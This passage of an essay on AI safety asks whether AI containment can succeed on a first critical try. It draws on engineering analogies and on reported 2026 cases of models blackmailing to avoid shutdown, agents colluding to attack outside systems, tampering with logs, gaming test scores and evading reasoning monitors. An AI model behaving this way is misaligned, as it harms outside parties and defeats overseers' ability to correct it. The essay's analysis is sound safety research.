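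On these figures, which rest on cautious assumptions, there was a 7% to 10% chance that at least one device would fail. All of them worked, but they probably would have even if the risk had been 10%, so this one success is very weak evidence about whether the true risk was 10%, 1% or much less.

Nobody could test the whole Webb telescope in the conditions it would face. With the sunshield open, it didn't fit into any vacuum chamber, and gravity made it sag in ways that pulleys could only partly correct. Engineers tested the telescope and the sunshield separately before joining them. NASA announced in 2020 that the sunshield had successfully completed its final large deployment tests. But in Aerospace America's *How NASA Decided Webb Was Ready* (2022), two NASA engineers who had to advise on whether to run another deployment test write that no single one had given entirely satisfactory results.

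They advised against it because each test caused wear. The sunshield's material breaks down with repeated folding, and handling it gives people more chances to make mistakes. Some recent problems had come from gravity or from the tests themselves, so another test might have damaged the telescope without revealing anything about how it would behave in space. The two engineers estimated a 0.1% to 2% chance that an interaction nobody could test would ruin the mission.

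Webb's builders compensated for the missing trial with time, money and inspection. The design allowed for some misalignment and extra warmth. Before launch, specialists checked about 600 points on the telescope. Human errors still added $600 million and 18 months to the project. For example, a cleaning solvent damaged valves, and dozens of screws came loose in a vibration test. Because these errors happened on the ground, people could find and repair them.

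### How often first attempts succeed

Apollo 11 and Webb are famous partly because they worked, so they are a poor guide to the usual odds of success. From 1960 to 2020, space agencies launched 47 missions to Mars. In the table, each launch counts once, and a mission is a partial success if it achieved only some of its aims, for example if its orbiter worked but its lander crashed.

| Launched | Missions | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
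|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1969 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 1970 to 1999 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2000 to 2020 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The full-success rate was 25% in both of the first two periods and then rose to 80%. All eight full successes before 2000 came from the 13 American attempts. The Soviet Union and Russia made 18 attempts in those years without a full success, although their engineers knew the same physics. NASA lost two missions in 1999. SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* describes how one of them entered the Martian atmosphere because of a navigation error. NASA investigated these losses, and all nine of its launches to Mars since then have succeeded.

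India and the United Arab Emirates each reached Mars on its first attempt, in 2014 and 2021. They could learn from half a century of other countries' failures.

New rockets have a worse record than recent Mars missions. Eleven orbital rockets from American makers first flew between 2017 and 2025, and four succeeded on their first flight: SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, NASA's Space Launch System, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan and Blue Origin's New Glenn. Falcon Heavy was new mainly in combining three boosters of a type that had already flown dozens of times. All six small rockets from start-ups failed, as did SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown. Companies can accept this failure rate because they expect to fly again and usually don't put anything irreplaceable on a first flight.

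### Two calculations about nuclear explosions

Sometimes engineers can't run even partial trials and have to rely on calculation alone. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts one example, a wartime worry raised by the physicist Edward Teller that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by starting runaway fusion. Physicists on the bomb project had to settle the question on paper.

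Three of them wrote a version of the argument in 1946, a year after the first test. When nitrogen nuclei in hot air fuse, they release energy and heat the air around them. Hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off light that escapes. The reaction can spread only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor at each temperature T:

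$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy release}}$$

If S is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the worst case, in which nuclei reacted whenever they touched, each reaction released the largest plausible amount of energy, and all of that energy stayed nearby. Even then, S never fell below about 1.6.

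The 60% margin is less alarming than it sounds, because S fell that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. By the report's method, heating a large enough volume of air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In so large a volume, the light would also take more energy from the electrons on its way out, which the report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calls "a further safety factor". The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

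Eight years later, American weapon designers made a calculation that was badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 too:

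$$^{7}\text{Li} + n \rightarrow {}^{4}\text{He} + {}^{3}\text{H} + n$$

This reaction makes tritium (³H) without using up the neutron, so the bomb had far more fuel than its designers thought. Radioactive fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Both groups used the same physics and were short of experimental data. But the Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, so leaving out a reaction made their answer too low. The physicists who studied the atmosphere only needed to show that the yield of a reaction could not exceed a limit. They assumed the worst case for what they didn't know about nitrogen, so a mistake about how easily it fuses couldn't have made the danger greater than they had calculated. A forecast of an AI's most likely behaviour resembles the Bravo estimate. An argument like the one about the atmosphere would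 require a worst case for what the AI could do, and nobody knows how to calculate one for a superintelligence.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a worst-case argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using claims that particle accelerators could not destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The total probability of the catastrophe is

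$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk of catastrophe if its own argument is correct. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk of catastrophe given such a mistake is also one in 1,000, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. A second argument that relies on different assumptions would help more, as would having other people look for mistakes in the first.

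An activity that sounds dangerous may not be, even if the argument for its safety is wrong, because the catastrophe may still be extremely unlikely for other reasons. That was a reasonable view about igniting the atmosphere, since physicists later found it very hard to start large fusion reactions even on purpose. It is harder to take that view of an AI that would take over if its containment failed, because P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, could be close to 1.

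### Questions that experiments cannot settle

Nuclear engineers had already argued about this in the 1970s. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but cannot answer with it. One of his examples was the effect of very small doses of radiation. Detecting an increase of half a percent in the mutation rate of mice would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which would take 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years to measure. Littlewood and Strigini later described the same limit for software. Weinberg concluded that scientists should say openly where their knowledge ended.

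Wolf Häfele, who had led West Germany's fast-breeder reactor project, took up the same problem in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1974). Engineers had traditionally improved their machines by letting some of them fail. Häfele thought they could no longer do this with reactors, because the accidents would be too serious. They could divide a reactor into parts and test each one, which would make the remaining risk very small. But they could never test the whole system in its worst accident, so some of the risk would stay hypothetical. He called this condition "hypotheticality".

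The world has since carried out part of Weinberg's impossible experiment by operating power reactors for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five large reactors have had their cores melt, or one for every 4,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. A 1975 American government study had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years for the reactors it examined. The comparison is rough, since Chernobyl was a very different design and the three reactors at Fukushima failed for the same reason. People could make the comparison only because they survived the accidents, so Häfele's problem is worse for a critical try than for reactors.

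### Which conditions of success hold for AI

The successful projects shared several features, though not every project had all of them. Webb, for example, was far from simple and needed about 20 years of work to compensate.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Known laws | The ignition calculation | Only for the individual steps of the computation |
| Parts that engineers can test alone | Apollo, Webb | Hardly for the AI itself, better for the equipment around it |
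| No opponent | All of them | Not if the AI works against people |
| A simple design | The Apollo take-off engine | Not for the AI, possibly for some containment |

Developers know exactly how an AI multiplies and adds its numbers, but they have no theory that predicts its decisions from that arithmetic. NASA had good theories of how valves, fuels and orbits behave, so its engineers could predict most of what a spacecraft would do.

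Yudkowsky thinks almost none of the conditions hold. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use the methods that work for space probes to build a contagious virus that safely reverses ageing. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start from a design that should work, according to science, unless something surprising happens, and no such design exists for the virus. Yudkowsky believes people understand ageing much better than they understand how an AI thinks.

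The best reply is that people can inspect and test an AI far more easily than a spacecraft. Webb's engineers had one sunshield, and every test added wear. An AI developer can copy a system a million times, put each copy in a different situation, and then restore each one to exactly its original state. The Mars Observer board had no data from the decisive minutes, whereas a developer can record every number inside an AI as it acts. If people catch an AI attempting something dangerous in a trial, they can study the attempt in detail.

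Easy testing is an advantage, and it would probably have saved Mars Observer. It works best against faults like the leaking valves, which behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. It helps less against an opponent that can tell a test from the real case, and a complete record of an AI's numbers is useful only as far as people can interpret them. So the reply weakens Yudkowsky's case on the first two conditions but has little effect on the third.

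The conditions hold much better for some kinds of containment than for the AI being contained. A power switch works by well-known physical laws, and engineers can make it simple and test it repeatedly by itself. It can still fail if an AI persuades people not to use it. It also must not depend on anything the AI controls. Viking 1's automatic transmitter program failed to save the mission because it depended on the same antenna instructions as everything else.

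## Trials on weaker AI systems and how far their lessons carry

Developers can test an AI far more often than NASA could test a spacecraft. Those tests prepare them for a critical try only if enough of the lessons carry over, and the last premise of the one-chance argument is that too few will. In 2022 people argued about this mostly from analogies and reasoning, but by the end of 2026 they also had evidence from AI systems that had misbehaved.

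*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes an imaginary Greek city whose philosophers try to find a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy's brain will change as he grows up, and as dictator he will have power he never had as a child. He also knows that the philosophers are watching him and that bigger people will punish him if he misbehaves.

An AI could differ from its trials in the same three ways: it could be more capable than the AIs people tested, face a situation unlike any test, or have recognised the tests as tests. To study capability, researchers have to compare weaker models with stronger ones, and to study new situations, they have to test a model in ones its training didn't cover. Recognition is the hardest to study because researchers need to know how the model interprets its surroundings.

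### Training that carried over to new situations

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that read about an engineer's plan to shut it down might threaten to reveal the engineer's affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The paper measured how often the model chose the harmful option in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The model's training text predates the publication of these tests, so it couldn't have read about them.

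The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 invented dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, each showing an AI behaving properly. This helped surprisingly little, but the training worked much better when the AI in the examples also explained its values. They then tried conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI has no harmful action to take or refuse. The table gives the amount of text in millions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

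| Extra training | Millions of tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with good reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The improvement seems to have come from the reasons given in the answers. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

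In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. In further experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through a later stage of training that rewarded the model for its results.

Training on test-like cases was inefficient. Worse, it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general, which is why Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, though, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

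So what a model learns in one kind of situation can carry over to a very different one, which counts against the view that training only teaches a model to pass the specific test it is given. But every situation in the study was artificial and harmless, and the models were small or medium-sized. Anthropic has applied the methods to each model it has released since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models get larger.

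Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, provide a little of that evidence. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. They also beat the methods that 28 experienced human researchers devised in up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for Christiano's hope that AIs will help with alignment before they become dangerous. However, the study covered only faults that public tests already measure, and an AI attempting a takeover might have one that nobody has written a test for.

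### Training that did not carry over

Anthropic's researchers don't think good transfer is the norm. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods transfer well and others don't. It suggests that developers have to check for transfer each time.

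One difficulty is that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour can end up with different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they gave models different documents about their intended values before training them on the examples. Developers can use such documents to improve transfer, as Li and colleagues did, but someone who knows only the examples can't tell how a model will behave in other situations.

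A method of supervision can also become less useful as models become more capable. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, so people and other AIs can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that worked well on one model might therefore miss more misbehavior in the next, even if the newer model is no more inclined to misbehave. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

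### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

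METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to find out why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor, adds in a post of the same title that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

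OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later and found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

| Model | How its reasoning described the real systems | What it did |
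|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed |
| An internal research model | A copy of the whole internet | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted records |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Entered an outside system after eight failed attempts to abandon the task |

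At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now also blamed two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

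The investigators reached this view partly by replaying the incidents from a chosen moment with one detail changed. In unchanged replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years lowered the rate only to 67%. Telling the model that it lacked permission had a much larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the person in charge reduced it to zero.

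According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. It then paused the riskier tests, built a monitor that can stop a run in progress, and asked outside testers to confirm beforehand that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution. Testers must now also state limits as instructions rather than as facts about the environment, because a stated fact could turn out to be false.

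Anthropic had partly foreseen these failures, having described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it overlooked the tests, especially those that other organisations ran. Its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the faults were. They had never included an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

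The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The delay was tolerable because the damage was limited. Anthropic found no sign that any of the Claude models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. During a critical try, people might not have seven months to notice a problem, and the AI might alter its records.

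OpenAI's agents interfered with records. Greenblatt's summary mentions attempts to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts investigators examined were spoofed. If an AI can alter the record of its behaviour, developers can't rely on that record being complete.

### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

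Anthropic simulated the incidents to find out whether its newer models had the same faults. In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and another new model, Opus 5, did so about 30% of the time. That looks like clear progress within a few months. Mythos 5.1 was also the most capable Claude model that Anthropic compared, so greater capability had not brought worse behaviour.

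The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% rate may therefore overstate how often they would do the same to a system they believed was real. But they might also convince themselves that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

People usually worry about the opposite error, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate u. If it recognises a fraction r of the tests, testers will measure a rate of

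$$m = (1-r)\,u$$

An old model with u = 10% that recognises one test in five will score 8%. A new model with the same u that recognises four tests in five will score 2%. The developers would see a fourfold improvement, although only the model's ability to spot a test had changed. To correct for this, they would need to know r, the share of tests the model recognises, and a model doesn't always mention what it has noticed in its written reasoning.

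A similar disagreement followed a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer ones behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

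*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model and its safety tests. According to the card, the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good results from such a model on other alignment tests would therefore be weaker evidence than the same results from a model that rarely recognised a test.

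More realistic tests would reduce r, as Kokotajlo suggested, but the 2026 incidents show that they can also cause harm. The most realistic test of whether a model will attack outside systems is one in which it can attack them, and that was how the harm happened. In an equally realistic test of whether an AI would take over, humans could permanently lose control.

### Why a low risk today says little about the next margin

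Developers sometimes combine their evidence into a single argument that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, does this partly by arguing that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists ways this could be wrong, including sudden changes as models grow and models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

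Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they thought this was mainly due to the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

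Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, it separates two reasons for safety with very different consequences. An AI that is too weak to take over is safe whatever its goals and however poor its containment. That reason no longer holds once someone builds a strong enough AI, and until then the lack of disasters is almost no evidence of how well the containment works.

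The Elo formula shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is 800 rating points weaker than the people containing it, and its successor is 200 points stronger than they are. The table gives the people's expected score with and without safeguards worth 400 points.

| | AI 800 points weaker | AI 200 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 99.0% | 24% |
| Safeguards worth 400 points | 99.9% | 76% |

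Against the weaker AI, the people nearly always win, with or without the safeguards. Even if the safeguards were useless, they would have a 37% chance of winning 100 contests in a row, so a perfect record would not show that the safeguards work. Against the stronger AI, the same safeguards raise the people's chance of winning from less than half to 76%, which is still far too low for a critical try.

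As with handicaps in chess and Go, developers can measure how much their safeguards help only against opponents strong enough to win sometimes. They could test the safeguards against the strongest AI they have, in an environment where a loss does no harm, and deliberately weaken the defenders so that the AI sometimes wins. But they would then have to assume that the result also holds for a stronger AI and full-strength defenders.

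### Predicting capability one model ahead

If people knew how much stronger the next model would be, they could at least try to increase their safeguards in time. The best public record of progress is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale. Epoch AI says the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

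This was faster than the earlier trend, so a forecast based on the trend would have been too low. At the old rate, five points is a little over four months of progress, so the forecast would probably have been off by months rather than years. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Because two companies reached nearly the same score at nearly the same time, general capability seems to depend on more than one laboratory's lucky discovery. Predicting general capability one model ahead therefore looks feasible, though forecasters should allow for an error of several months' progress.

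The skills that matter for containment may improve less steadily than the average. Someone who followed only the index would have seen a moderate gain from Fable 5.2 and missed the jump in unwritten reasoning by Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released with it. A model's willingness to do harm also doesn't follow from its score, since Mythos 5 was more willing than several weaker Claude models.

Developers and evaluators can disagree about models that already exist. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AIs that speed up AI research, because they could make later progress much faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR couldn't settle the question even with access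 to extensive non-public data, so forecasts of when the next model will cross a more dangerous threshold should have wide error bars.

People would also need a rule for converting a capability forecast into a margin. In simple games where weaker AIs oversee stronger ones, researchers have generally found that oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap grows. Results like these could help people estimate how much more protection they need, but only if the relationship holds outside the games and for gaps much larger than those measured.

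### Small thefts and the billion-dollar loan

Christiano and Marks think people can learn a great deal by finding failures in weaker AIs, fixing them and moving on to the next model. Marks co-authored two examples of such work, *Teaching Claude Why* and *Model Spec Midtraining*. The break-ins offer some further support for this view, because investigators could replay what had happened, found conditions that changed the models' behaviour, and had a newer model to test within months.

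Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the biased reasoning, although it had become less common over time and more alignment training reduced it. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would reliably address that cause. A developer who trains a fault away without knowing its cause has less reason to expect it to stay away in a stronger model.

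The models of 2026 did serious things for the sake of a test score, and people found out. Yudkowsky's dishonest borrower, by contrast, repays ten dollars in the hope of stealing a billion. It is fortunate that the models didn't wait, because developers can learn from an AI that misbehaves when it has little to gain. But they can only catch the AIs that don't wait. As developers remove those, the AIs that remain will be the safe ones and any that are waiting, and, as in the earlier example with three hypotheses, developers can't tell these apart by their clean records.

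Developers could give a model a series of apparent opportunities to misbehave, each more valuable than the last, and see whether it misbehaves more often as the stakes rise. If it does, they have a warning and may be able to extrapolate to higher stakes. If it never misbehaves, either it is trustworthy or none of the opportunities was large or convincing enough.

A series of successful predictions would be better evidence for Christiano and Marks's view. Before each release, developers could write down how often they expect the new model to misbehave in real use, based only on what they learned from weaker models. If these forecasts were right for several generations in a row, including in situations that none of the tests resembled, developers could reasonably rely more on the next forecast. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers examined the models' internal activity and found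 that the models hadn't suspected a test.

Yudkowsky's view would gain support if test results kept improving while incidents in real use became worse. An even clearer sign would be a model that had deliberately behaved well in trials so that people would trust it with more, though people would be lucky to find one while it was still weak. So far, neither side has the result it needs. Most of the forecasts have not been made, and the Claude break-ins, though serious, involved models pursuing tasks that people had given them.

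In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is compatible with his earlier view that experiments teach a lot, since he also expected companies to have too little reason to apply the lessons. But a model that has learned to satisfy its graders will tend to do well in trials too, which would make the trials less informative.

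Anthropic tested part of this concern by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models, whose training had been better checked, did nothing as severe. The experiment, described in Anthropic's August post, suggests that bad lessons can transfer as widely as the good ones in *Teaching Claude Why*.

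It also suggests finding and repairing such tasks before training. Anthropic had stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even so, some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks. Before the freeze, the company had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them.

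## Choosing a margin that cannot be measured

At the end of 2026 nobody knew how large an advantage people would need against an AI a few generations ahead, but developers were still choosing a margin with every release. Engineers who can't calculate a load exactly have long handled this problem by making a structure several times stronger than they think it needs to be.

### How engineers set a factor of safety

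They express the margin as a factor of safety:

$$n = \frac{\text{load at which it fails}}{\text{largest load expected}}$$

A rope that is meant to carry one tonne and breaks at ten has a safety factor of ten, which is roughly the factor used for lift ropes. Aircraft frames usually have a safety factor of 1.5.

Engineers learned many of these numbers from failures. On 28 December 1879, the middle of the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in a storm while a train was crossing it, killing about 75 people. Its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance for wind. British officials then told bridge builders to allow for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot and to make the ironwork four times as strong as that pressure required. The Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890, followed the new rule and is still in use.

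The factor of four would not have helped Bouch by itself, because four times a load of zero is zero. A multiplier also fails when designers plan for the wrong kind of load. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 42 miles an hour, much weaker than the steady wind its designers had allowed for. They hadn't foreseen that the wind would make the roadway twist until it broke apart.

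A factor of safety works when people's estimate of the load is off by less than that factor. When the method of attack is unknown, their estimate may be off by far more. In cryptography, where each bit of margin doubles the work an attacker must do, a factor of four is two bits. New mathematics reduced the work of breaking RSA-129 by about 55 bits in 17 years.

If people knew how wrong their estimates of the rating gap between themselves and an AI tend to be, they could calculate a margin that allows for the error. The table shows how many extra rating points they would need for an expected score of 99%, if their errors follow a normal distribution. The typical error is the standard deviation, so about two thirds of estimates are off by less than that.

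| Typical error in the estimated gap | Margin needed for 99% |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 800 points |
| 500 points | about 1,400 points |
| 1,000 points | about 2,400 points |
| 2,000 points | about 4,700 points |

When the typical error is large, nearly all of the margin covers ignorance rather than bad luck. An error of 1,000 points is plausible, since titotal's games with Stockfish gave an estimate for queen odds that was about 1,400 points too low for a later engine. But nobody knows which row of the table applies to an AGI.

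### What a large margin costs

Aircraft have a much smaller safety factor than lifts because extra metal makes them heavier. Engineers compensate by measuring loads more carefully and inspecting the frame more often.

Extra restrictions make an AI less useful in a similar way. An AI that gave its operators one yes-or-no answer a day would provide 365 bits of information a year, enough to spell out fewer than 80 letters. It would be hard for such an AI to do much damage through its answers, but also hard for it to design a medicine. If the operators loosen the restriction until the AI can explain a new medicine in full, they have to decide whether to trust pages of reasoning they may not understand.

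A developer that accepts this loss of useful work may also lose customers to a less careful rival, and everyone else's safety then depends on the rival's margin. Over-building is therefore most attractive for safeguards that barely reduce the AI's useful work, such as a simple power switch, and least attractive for limits on what the AI may read, write or do.

### Smaller steps between trials

Developers could instead reduce how far they have to extrapolate. Kaufman's value for a knight rises from 200 rating points in the weakest pairing to 300 in the next and 600 in the strongest. Someone who assumed the value stayed at 200 would be wrong by 100 points for the next pairing and by 400 for the strongest. If such errors favoured the stronger side, a margin of 300 points would cover the 100-point error but not the 400-point one.

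Smaller steps also mean more of them, and each could go wrong. Suppose a rise in capability of Δ between trials brings a small risk of disaster, cΔᵃ, where c and a are constants. If people cover a total rise D in n equal steps, the total risk is roughly

$$n \cdot c\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^{a} = cD^{a}\,n^{1-a}$$

Suppose the risk of a step up in capability is proportional to the step's size raised to the power a. If a is 2, dividing a rise in capability into ten equal steps reduces the total risk to a tenth of what one large step would carry. If a is 1, dividing the rise doesn't change the total risk. If each step instead carries a fixed risk regardless of its size, taking more steps increases the total. If the margin absorbs small errors but fails against large ones, that is a reason to think a is greater than 1. But an AI that waits for a sure win could become dangerous at one particular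 level of capability, and people will cross that level in a single step whether their steps are large or small.

Smaller steps help only if developers also spend enough time studying each model before building on it. Several proposals in 2026 were meant to secure that time.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months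 a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak to show the problems that researchers would have used the time to study. Researchers can now learn a lot from current models, and he argues in the essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on those lessons applying to more capable AI, which puts him much nearer to Christiano than to Yudkowsky.

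In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AIs that improve AIs, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic would try a voluntary 14-day version. It had also delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

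*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time this would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the same organisation's model of AI progress.

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
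|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

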